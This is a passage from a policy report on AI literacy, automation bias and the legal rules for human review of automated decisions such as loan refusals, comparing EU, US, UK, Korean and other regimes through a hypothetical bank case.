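Self-ratings are cheaper to collect and long dominated the field. In mid-2024, *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* found 16 instruments, of which only three were tests. Researchers have since added several more. These are some of the main ones:

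| Instrument | Type | Length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILS | Self-rating | 12 items | Awareness, use, evaluation, ethics |
| SNAIL | Self-rating | 31 items | Technical understanding, critical appraisal, practical use |
| MAILS | Self-rating | 10 items in the short form | Knowledge and skills, plus confidence and self-management |
| AI literacy test | Test | 30 multiple-choice questions and a sorting question | What AI is, how it works and how people should use it |
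| GLAT | Test | 20 questions | Generative AI |
| AICOS | Test | 51 questions, or 12 in the short form | Understanding, applying, creating and detecting AI, plus ethics and generative AI |

Knowledge tests and self-ratings of AI literacy barely agree. When 514 German-speaking adults took the AICOS test, their scores had a correlation of 0.58 with another knowledge test but only 0.04 with their self-ratings on MAILS. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three comparisons between tests and self-ratings and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). At that correlation, if a large bank chose the half of its staff who rated themselves highest, their average test score would be at only about the 52nd percentile of all staff.

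All three comparisons came from one research programme and used versions of MAILS, so other scales may do somewhat better. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared different parts of a self-rating scale and a test among 288 teachers. The correlations were still low, between 0.07 and 0.24, and some groups of teachers overestimated themselves while others underestimated themselves.

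Some self-ratings are more informative. Verí describes a 13-item scale by Lau and colleagues on which people rate their critical thinking when using AI, including how they verify its answers. In a fact-checking task with a chatbot, people with higher scores judged the truth of claims more accurately.

A good test score doesn't show that someone can oversee a system either. GLAT scores predicted students' performance on tasks with generative AI better than self-ratings did, but the test contains no loan files. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that when people work with AI in an assessment, the AI does well on many of the tasks by itself, so a high score may be weak evidence of the person's own ability. For the bank's officers, a seeded-error test would be more useful than any instrument in the table, because it measures the skill the bank needs.

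### What the public knows

Among 2,131 German-speaking adults who took the short AICOS, the median score was 8 out of 12. That suggests a fair grasp of the basics, but the test does not measure whether people know what to do when an automated system refuses them something.

Surveys about rights are mostly too general to show whether people know about specific ones, such as being able to ask a bank to explain a credit decision. The Lisbon Council's *Awareness of Fundamental Rights Applied Online* reports that 59% of people in the EU's 2025 Eurobarometer survey knew that fundamental rights apply online, three percentage points fewer than a year earlier. The figure was 82% in the Netherlands and 39% in Bulgaria.

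HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* reports that 51% of people in the 2026 survey thought the EU protected their digital rights well, up from 44%. This measures trust in the law, not knowledge of how to use it.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), surveyed more than 7,800 adults and found that awareness of information rights had increased, but more than a quarter said they trusted organisations less with their data than a year before (MLex's *Trust in organizations’ use of personal data declines, UK privacy regulator says* (2026)). The ICO also commissioned 11 questions on AI and automated decisions in March 2026. The ICO's *Views of the public* lists their topics as awareness, use, comfort and priorities for safeguards, but does not list whether people had ever challenged an automated decision.

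### Enthusiasm, trust and self-assessment

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report seven studies in which people with lower AI literacy were keener to use AI. Most people expect the opposite. The researchers also surveyed 36 executives at a European insurance company, all of whom said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

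One of the seven studies compared 27 countries. The other six tested people's knowledge of AI and had between 234 and 1,099 participants each, including one with a representative sample of 1,006 American adults. In the smallest, students rated on a five-point scale how much of their written assignments they would leave to a chatbot. Their willingness was on average 0.05 points lower for each additional right answer on a 25-question test, or half a point lower for ten more right answers.

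Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are keener on it because it seems magical to them. A program that writes a love poem inspires awe in someone who believes this requires feelings, but less in someone who knows the program has learned patterns from text. The survey data fit this account, since people with lower literacy were more likely to call AI magical, and this statistically explained part of their enthusiasm. They were keener even though they thought AI was less capable and feared it more.

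The country comparison is the weakest part of the evidence. It used AI jobs, programming activity and coursework as a stand-in for literacy, and adjusting for countries' level of development shrank the link by about 40%. In the other studies, too, people with more knowledge may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

These results don't show that literacy protects people, because wanting to use AI is different from accepting its mistakes, and the pattern depends on the task. In an experiment with 1,006 people, higher literacy was associated with more willingness to rely on AI when the task didn't seem to need distinctly human qualities. Credit scoring, which is largely calculation, may well be such a task. If so, better-informed applicants might be more willing than others to rely on the bank's model.

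AI-literate users are not clearly better at judging their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems with ChatGPT. On average they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their results less accurately.

However, Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy with SNAIL, a self-rating scale. People who overrate their performance on the problems may also overrate their literacy on the scale, so the result doesn't show that actual knowledge makes self-assessment worse. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Finnish computing institute HIIT, reports that the research later grew to two experiments with about 500 participants. In it, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical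 to help people work well with AI.

### Trials of teaching the public

Short lessons often increase what people know, or say they know, about AI. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), interactive simulations raised scores on AI questions in three of four topics. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy at 55.2, compared with 51.4 in the control group. They did not rate themselves significantly better at recognising persuasion by AI.

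Changing how people respond to wrong answers is harder. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19 eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, and half of the suggestions were wrong. Before the puzzles, all the pupils read a short introduction to ChatGPT. A randomly chosen half also spent about three and a half minutes reading how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely.

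| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 19% | 37% |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. In the terms used for the bank's officers, the pupils' false override rate nearly doubled, while the rise in their hit rate could easily be due to chance. The lesson therefore seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, though even that is tentative with so few pupils. They also said they understood ChatGPT better than before. Across both groups, pupils rejected a wrong suggestion 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times.

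Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that got worse during the experiment. A general warning to be sceptical did not improve participants' performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, published by TRR 318, the German research centre where Peters and Scharlau work.

More specific information may work better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied less on an AI's wrong advice after reading a short warning that it did worse on unfamiliar data. A warning like this tells people when to be suspicious, as a note about career breaks would in the bank's case. General lessons don't always fail, though. Puppart and Aru also cite a five-minute lesson by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both excessive reliance and excessive distrust.

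The most encouraging classroom result comes from a longer lesson with practice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop in which they discussed common faults in chatbot answers, wrote prompts, judged the responses and decided whether to ask again. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

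Pupils who took the workshop used 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, about twice as often as the control group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct and got modestly higher final scores. They used nearly as many of the good prompts as the control group, so there is little sign that the workshop had made them suspicious of everything.

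The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils did not have to check facts against outside sources, which a borrower disputing a loan refusal would need to do.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) reports a mixed result on a different problem, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. Compared with a control group, a literacy lesson barely changed how often users' mistakes in a ranking task carried over into the chatbot's answers, but the chatbot became less likely to put the mistaken items in exactly the same positions.

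Little is known about whether these gains last. Puppart and Aru tested pupils immediately after they read the text, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. A pupil who learns to question a chatbot at 15 may not apply for a loan until 30, when both the systems and the law will have changed.

### Trials with professionals

Unlike pupils, professionals know the subject and can often check an AI's answer themselves. Training them in AI might therefore do more good, but few trials isolate its effect.

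The 44 Pakistani doctors described earlier had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet errors planted in ChatGPT's suggestions still lowered their scores. Doctors who received the planted errors had the correct diagnosis as their most likely one 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial shows that such a course is not enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had no group of untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the bias.

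Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were extremely familiar. This is limited evidence for training, because the clinicians rated their own familiarity, familiarity was not randomly assigned, and agreeing with an AI is often the right decision.

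The evidence is better for help given during the task. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the accuracy cues mentioned earlier helped doctors who already had AI training. Three of their six cases came with seriously wrong suggestions. The cues showed ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. The gain was 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

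The doctors may not have become any more AI literate, since the traffic light could have produced most of the effect by pointing to the doubtful cases. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. For the bank, the result supports changing the officers' screen more than giving them another course.

Practising on cases with known errors is closer to an overseer's work than listening to a lecture. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians train on simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. The idea is plausible, and earlier studies linking feedback to better results give it some indirect support, but it still needs a direct trial. Recognising a fault may not be enough. In the Washington hiring experiment, people who called the AI's advice poor were still influenced by it,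 though less strongly.

The bank could run such a trial much like its test of explanations. It would train five of its ten officers, chosen at random, and test both groups on seeded errors before the course, just afterwards and six months later. With so few officers, one unusually careful person could distort the result, so a regulator would learn more by pooling results from several banks.

### Whether people use their rights

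Public AI literacy works as a safeguard only if it leads more people to complain and their complaints lead to more corrected decisions, which none of these trials measured.

Data are also scarce on how many people use their rights to an explanation or a human review, and there appear to be no regular EU-wide figures. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey on the GDPR, 41% of people had heard of the right to have a say when decisions are automated, and 8% said they had used it. The 8% would amount to more than 30 million people, which is hard to believe. Some respondents may have counted any time they asked a company to let them speak to a person.

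American health insurance offers a more reliable comparison, although it covers all refusals, not just automated ones. The health policy organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the treatment requests that private Medicare Advantage plans denied in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. People probably appealed the denials that were easiest to overturn, so appeals against the rest would not all have succeeded. Still, many people with a good case probably never appealed. The figures don't show whether they lacked knowledge, time or energy, and a course would mainly help those who lacked knowledge.

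Organisations can also make people's knowledge of AI useless by withholding information. The ICO examined automated recruitment at more than 30 British employers and found that many did not give candidates transparent information, and that employers did not consistently ensure candidates could challenge decisions (Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations*).

The claim that public AI literacy is a safeguard therefore remains untested where it matters most, when people contest decisions made about them. Classroom evidence makes it plausible that practice helps people question a chatbot they are using. Contesting a bank's decision is a different task, because the applicant never sees the model and has to persuade someone else to act.

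A bank could test this at little cost by telling every refused applicant about the model and giving a random half of them a one-page guide to checking the explanation and asking for a review. On the earlier assumptions, the bank would correct about 15 wrongful refusals a month in the group without the guide. If it corrected 20 a month in the group with the guide, it would need about eleven months of data to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The bank should count corrected decisions as well as requests, because a guide that produced only more unsuccessful requests would take up applicants' time without protecting them.

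## Oversight and explanation rules outside the EU

Outside the EU, a refused borrower would rely mostly on credit and privacy laws, some of them decades old. Newer laws on AI and automated decisions have had an unsettled start. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes as the first "comprehensive AI law" in the United States. It never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

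The new Colorado law drops the requirement for impact assessments and focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for a review. Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

### Nine rules compared

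| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | What a human must be able to do | What must be explained, and to whom | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In force since the 1970s | Refusal of credit, by any method | Nothing | The main specific reasons, to the applicant | Federal regulators; applicants can sue |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force since 2019 | Automated decisions by federal agencies | Make the final decision at the two highest impact levels | The decision, to the person concerned, in more detail at higher levels | The Treasury Board, without fines |
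| China's Personal Information Protection Law | In force since November 2021 | Automated decisions with a major effect on someone | Decide if the person refuses a solely automated decision | The decision, to the person, on request | The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | "High-impact" AI, for example in loan screening | Supervise the system and intervene | Results, main criteria and an overview of training data, to users and affected people | The science ministry |
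| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Rules on automated decisions in force since 5 February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Intervene on request | Information about the decision, to the person | The data protection regulator; people can sue |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Output that materially influences an important decision | Review and override a refusal on request, where commercially reasonable | The decision and the system's role in it, to the person refused | The attorney general alone |
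| California's automated decision rules | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 | Important decisions without real human involvement | Decide another way if the person opts out, or hear an appeal | The system's logic and output, to the person, on request | The privacy agency and the attorney general |
| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; appears to be still before the lower house | High-risk AI | Review decisions on request | The decision, to the affected person | The data protection authority and sector regulators |
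| Council of Europe's AI convention | Open for signature since September 2024; appears not to be in force yet | AI that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Each country decides | Enough for affected people to contest a decision | Each country |

The convention and Brazil's bill would give a borrower little extra protection in the near future. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it lets each country choose how to deal with private companies such as the bank. Brazil's bill matters more because the country's current right to a review is unusually weak. Its data protection law lets people request a review of a solely automated decision, including a credit profile, but in 2019 lawmakers removed the requirement that a person do the review, so a bank could use another program to do it.

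### When a loan officer takes the decision out of the rules

California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to the National Law Review. The bank's loan decisions may therefore fall outside the rules, because a loan officer reads each file before a letter goes out. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out three conditions for real human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. An officer with ten minutes and the whole file should meet these conditions, but one who has four minutes and never reaches the employer's letter might fail the second, which would bring the bank back under the rules.

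The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies whether or not the officer is present, as long as the system's output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or recommending. The bank's model does both. Similarly, human review doesn't change a system's class under the AI Act.

Proving that an output affected a particular outcome is hard. The Colorado attorney general's draft rules of 6 October would therefore presume that an output influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this "conflates correlation with causation".

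Crenshaw is right that an officer's agreement with the bank's model proves little, since perfect officers who ignored the model would still agree with it in 9,500 of 10,000 cases. But the bank can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information, and the bank holds this evidence. A provisional decision that the officer recorded before seeing the score would help show this, so the presumption gives the bank a legal reason to keep such records.

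### What the human reviewer has to do

South Korea's law requires a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). This is close to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but without the list of five abilities. A draft of the government's implementing decree added an unusual requirement that companies publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Applicants would know whom to contact, but publishing the name would also make it easier to blame a supervisor who had little control over the system.

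Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is more demanding. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". The AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, whereas Colorado requires reviewers not to act on it. However, Colorado requires this review only after a refusal, and only if the applicant asks for it and it is commercially reasonable.

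The first draft of the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), adds many details. Where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who neither made the original decision nor reports to the person who did. Managers may not steer the reviewer or retaliate, and automated decision technology may not assist in the review. The company must answer within 45 days and, where possible, suspend the decision until then. Crenshaw calls the October version of these standards more prescriptive than the law.

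Two examples in the August draft show how much the reviewer would have to read. In the first, a landlord's system counts rental violations against a tenant although an investigation had cleared her. The software never had that information, so checking it would be pointless and the reviewer must look at the tenant's evidence. In the second, a shop refuses someone a store card because their credit score is too low, and the reviewer may stop after confirming that the software worked as intended. The woman whom the bank refused over her parental leave is in the tenant's position. She would get a proper review if she mentioned the leave, but if she wrote only that the refusal was unfair, the bank might just confirm that its software worked as intended.

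Under the draft, a full reversal of the original decision also indicates that the review was meaningful. Like an override rate, that is weak evidence unless someone checks whether the reversals were right. The proposed records, which include time stamps, the evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification, would be more useful. Colorado's law requires deployers to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years, so an authority could examine a refusal long after the applicant received it. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months.

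In Canada, a federal directive sets the human's role according to a system's potential impact. Federal agencies answer a questionnaire that places each system on one of four impact levels. The system can decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. The directive doesn't apply to banks, and a bill that would have regulated AI in private companies lapsed in January 2025.

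### What the applicant learns

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before they used machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she didn't meet a qualifying score or internal standards isn't enough. The regulation has no exception for complicated models, so a lender that can't work out why its model refused someone can't lawfully use that model to refuse credit.

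The lender must give specific and true reasons, but it need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have changed the result. "Length of employment" could satisfy the regulation even if the applicant cannot tell whether the problem was a new job or a gap in employment. If the lender used a credit bureau score, a separate federal law also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

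Colorado's draft rules would go further. If a score was one of the main reasons for a refusal, the company would have to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. The company would also have to disclose anything the system inferred, such as a low chance of repayment. A lender that already sends a notice under federal credit law could use that notice to give the reasons for a refusal, and would only have to add information about the system and the applicant's rights.

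Crenshaw argues that disclosed scores could help competitors and fraudsters reconstruct a lender's model, but this is unlikely with one score per applicant. Crenshaw's objection about data sources is stronger. The October draft would require companies to identify each source by name and would presume that they know where a data broker got its information. A bank that buys data through several intermediaries could find this very difficult. But applicants can't correct a false record if they don't know who holds it.

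Consumer groups want stronger rules than the draft offers, and the privacy organisation EPIC joined two others in calling for them in October. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asks for reasons specific to each decision and records of what human reviewers considered, in a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*.

South Korea requires companies to explain an AI system's results and main criteria and to give an overview of its training data. FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* says they must do this only as far as technically possible. In the EU, by contrast, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. The overview of training data would probably help a researcher or regulator more than someone refused a loan.

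### Who enforces the rules

Colorado's law grants a detailed right, but the state initially budgeted little to enforce it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which creates no new right for individuals to sue. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first financial year, based on an estimate that it would need 0.4 of an additional employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

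South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a large bank. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* reports that, before the law took effect, the government was considering a grace period. The government later promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The older American credit law is stronger in this respect because applicants can take the lender to court themselves. They can claim compensation and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and a group of applicants can sue together.

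Colorado also faces pressure from the federal government. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal from July that singled out the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though Colorado had already repealed it.

### The bank's refusal in three places

Suppose the woman who took parental leave applies to a bank in South Korea, California or the United Kingdom. The model gives her a score of 41, four points below the cut-off, and an officer who has four minutes to review the file agrees with the refusal.

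South Korea's AI Basic Act names loan screening as a possible high-impact use, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The bank must decide whether its own system qualifies and can ask the science ministry for an assessment. If the system qualifies, the applicant should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria. The country's older credit information law is more useful to her because it lets people ask about an automated credit assessment, submit information in their favour and request a new calculation. She could send the employer's letter, but the model can't distinguish parental leave from unemployment, so a new calculation might well give her 41 again. She needs a person to read the letter, which the right to recalculation doesn't guarantee.

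California's new rules on automated decisions cover lending, but they give the typical bank borrower almost nothing. The privacy law behind them exempts data already covered by a federal financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and this includes most of what a bank collects for a personal loan. Where the rules do apply, the lender must give notice before using the system and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. The borrower can also ask how the system used her data and what output it produced. Without these protections, a borrower refused a bank loan would have to rely on federal credit law, which should give her the reason for the refusal but no right to a human review. Colorado's law reaches some of the data that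 California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), so from January she would be better off there.

In the United Kingdom, her rights to challenge the decision depend on whether the officer's four minutes amounted to meaningful involvement. If they did, the special safeguards for automated decisions don't apply, and she can obtain a copy of her data but can't insist on a new review. If they didn't, the bank must give her information about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The ICO's guidance has long said that human involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. The bank holds the logs that would help her case. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet* into account when deciding how much the bank must explain, but they don't have to follow it.

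She can't be sure in any of the three places that someone will read the employer's letter. Colorado's draft rules come closest to ensuring this, if she asks for a review and the bank can't show that a review would be commercially unreasonable.

### Review before the decision or after it

Before February 2026, British law had the same general ban on solely automated decisions as Article 22 of the GDPR. The 2025 Act now lets organisations make most such decisions if they offer the safeguards afterwards. The stricter rule still applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The European Commission's proposal to reword Article 22 would move EU law some way in the same direction.

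Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants, 250 of them wrongly, and wrongly recommends accepting another 250. Officers catch 40% of its errors and wrongly reverse 2% of its correct recommendations. Suppose also that the bank tells every refused applicant about the right to a later review, and that half of the wrongly refused and a tenth of the rightly refused use it. Each review takes 20 minutes and is as accurate as the officers' first check.

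| Arrangement | Hours a month | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful acceptances | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | 0 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Officers review every recommendation beforehand | 1,667 | 285 | 205 | 490 |
| Officers review only refusals beforehand | 500 | 150 | 305 | 455 |
| Refused applicants can ask for a review | 133 | 200 | 256 | 456 |

Reviewing every decision beforehand produces more wrongful refusals than the model does alone. The officers correct 100 wrongful refusals but turn down 135 applicants whom the model had rightly accepted. Officers with a hit rate of 70% and a false override rate of 1% would instead cut the wrongful refusals to about 143. The effect of a law that requires prior review therefore depends on the reviewers' accuracy, but none of the nine rules in the comparison requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

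The best argument for later review is that the applicant brings new information. An officer who reads 48 files a day has no reason to look at page 30, but a reviewer who has read the woman's objection does. The 40% in the table may therefore be too low for later review. Later review also takes far less time, and it doesn't tempt companies to hire people to sign letters they haven't read.

Review on request helps only the people who ask for it. In American Medicare Advantage plans, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of denials. If wrongly refused applicants requested reviews at that rate, the bank would correct 12 of the 250 wrongful refusals instead of 50. Those who don't ask may have the least time or confidence. Review after a decision also comes too late for some harms. A borrower may be able to wait 45 days for an answer, but a family that has lost its home or a patient who needs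 an operation can't. Colorado's draft would reduce this problem by suspending decisions during the review, but only where possible.

The table suggests requiring prior review only for refusals, a compromise that few general laws have adopted. In California, since 2025, a doctor or another qualified health professional, not an AI system alone, has had to make any health insurance decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews show how easily an insurer could comply with such a rule by having doctors sign refusals with little scrutiny. A right to ask for a second review would help catch errors the first one missed. At the bank, combining this right with prior review of refusals would leave about 120 wrongful refusals and take roughly 615 hours, little more than a third of the time needed to read every file.

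Human review before a decision is easiest to justify where a mistake would be severe and hard to reverse, and review afterwards where the person can wait and is likely to object. Canada's four impact levels roughly follow this logic. Review afterwards is probably enough for a personal loan, as long as the refusal letter mentions the model, gives the real reason and explains how to ask for a review.

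### Calls for lasting human control

Late in 2026, governments also began to call for human control of AI in a much broader sense. On 30 November, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

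Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the subject in Shenzhen earlier that month. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

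These statements concern a different danger from the one that oversight laws address. Article 14 and its foreign counterparts are written on the assumption that a company can already switch its system off, and are meant to ensure that someone notices when the system treats a particular person wrongly. Burnham is concerned that people might lose the ability to switch AI systems off or direct them at all. A bank could comply with every rule in the comparison without reducing that risk. Keeping all AI under human control would also not by itself stop a bank from refusing a woman because she took parental leave.

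Oversight laws are also more specific than the statements. A law identifies a system, a responsible organisation and usually an authority that can investigate. The statements so far bind nobody and include no test of whether humans are in control. Britain could therefore relax its rules on automated decisions in February and call for permanent human control in November without contradicting itself. To have any effect, the Manchester Compact will have to address the same problem as the European standard on oversight, which is how to tell a person who controls a system from one who only appears to.
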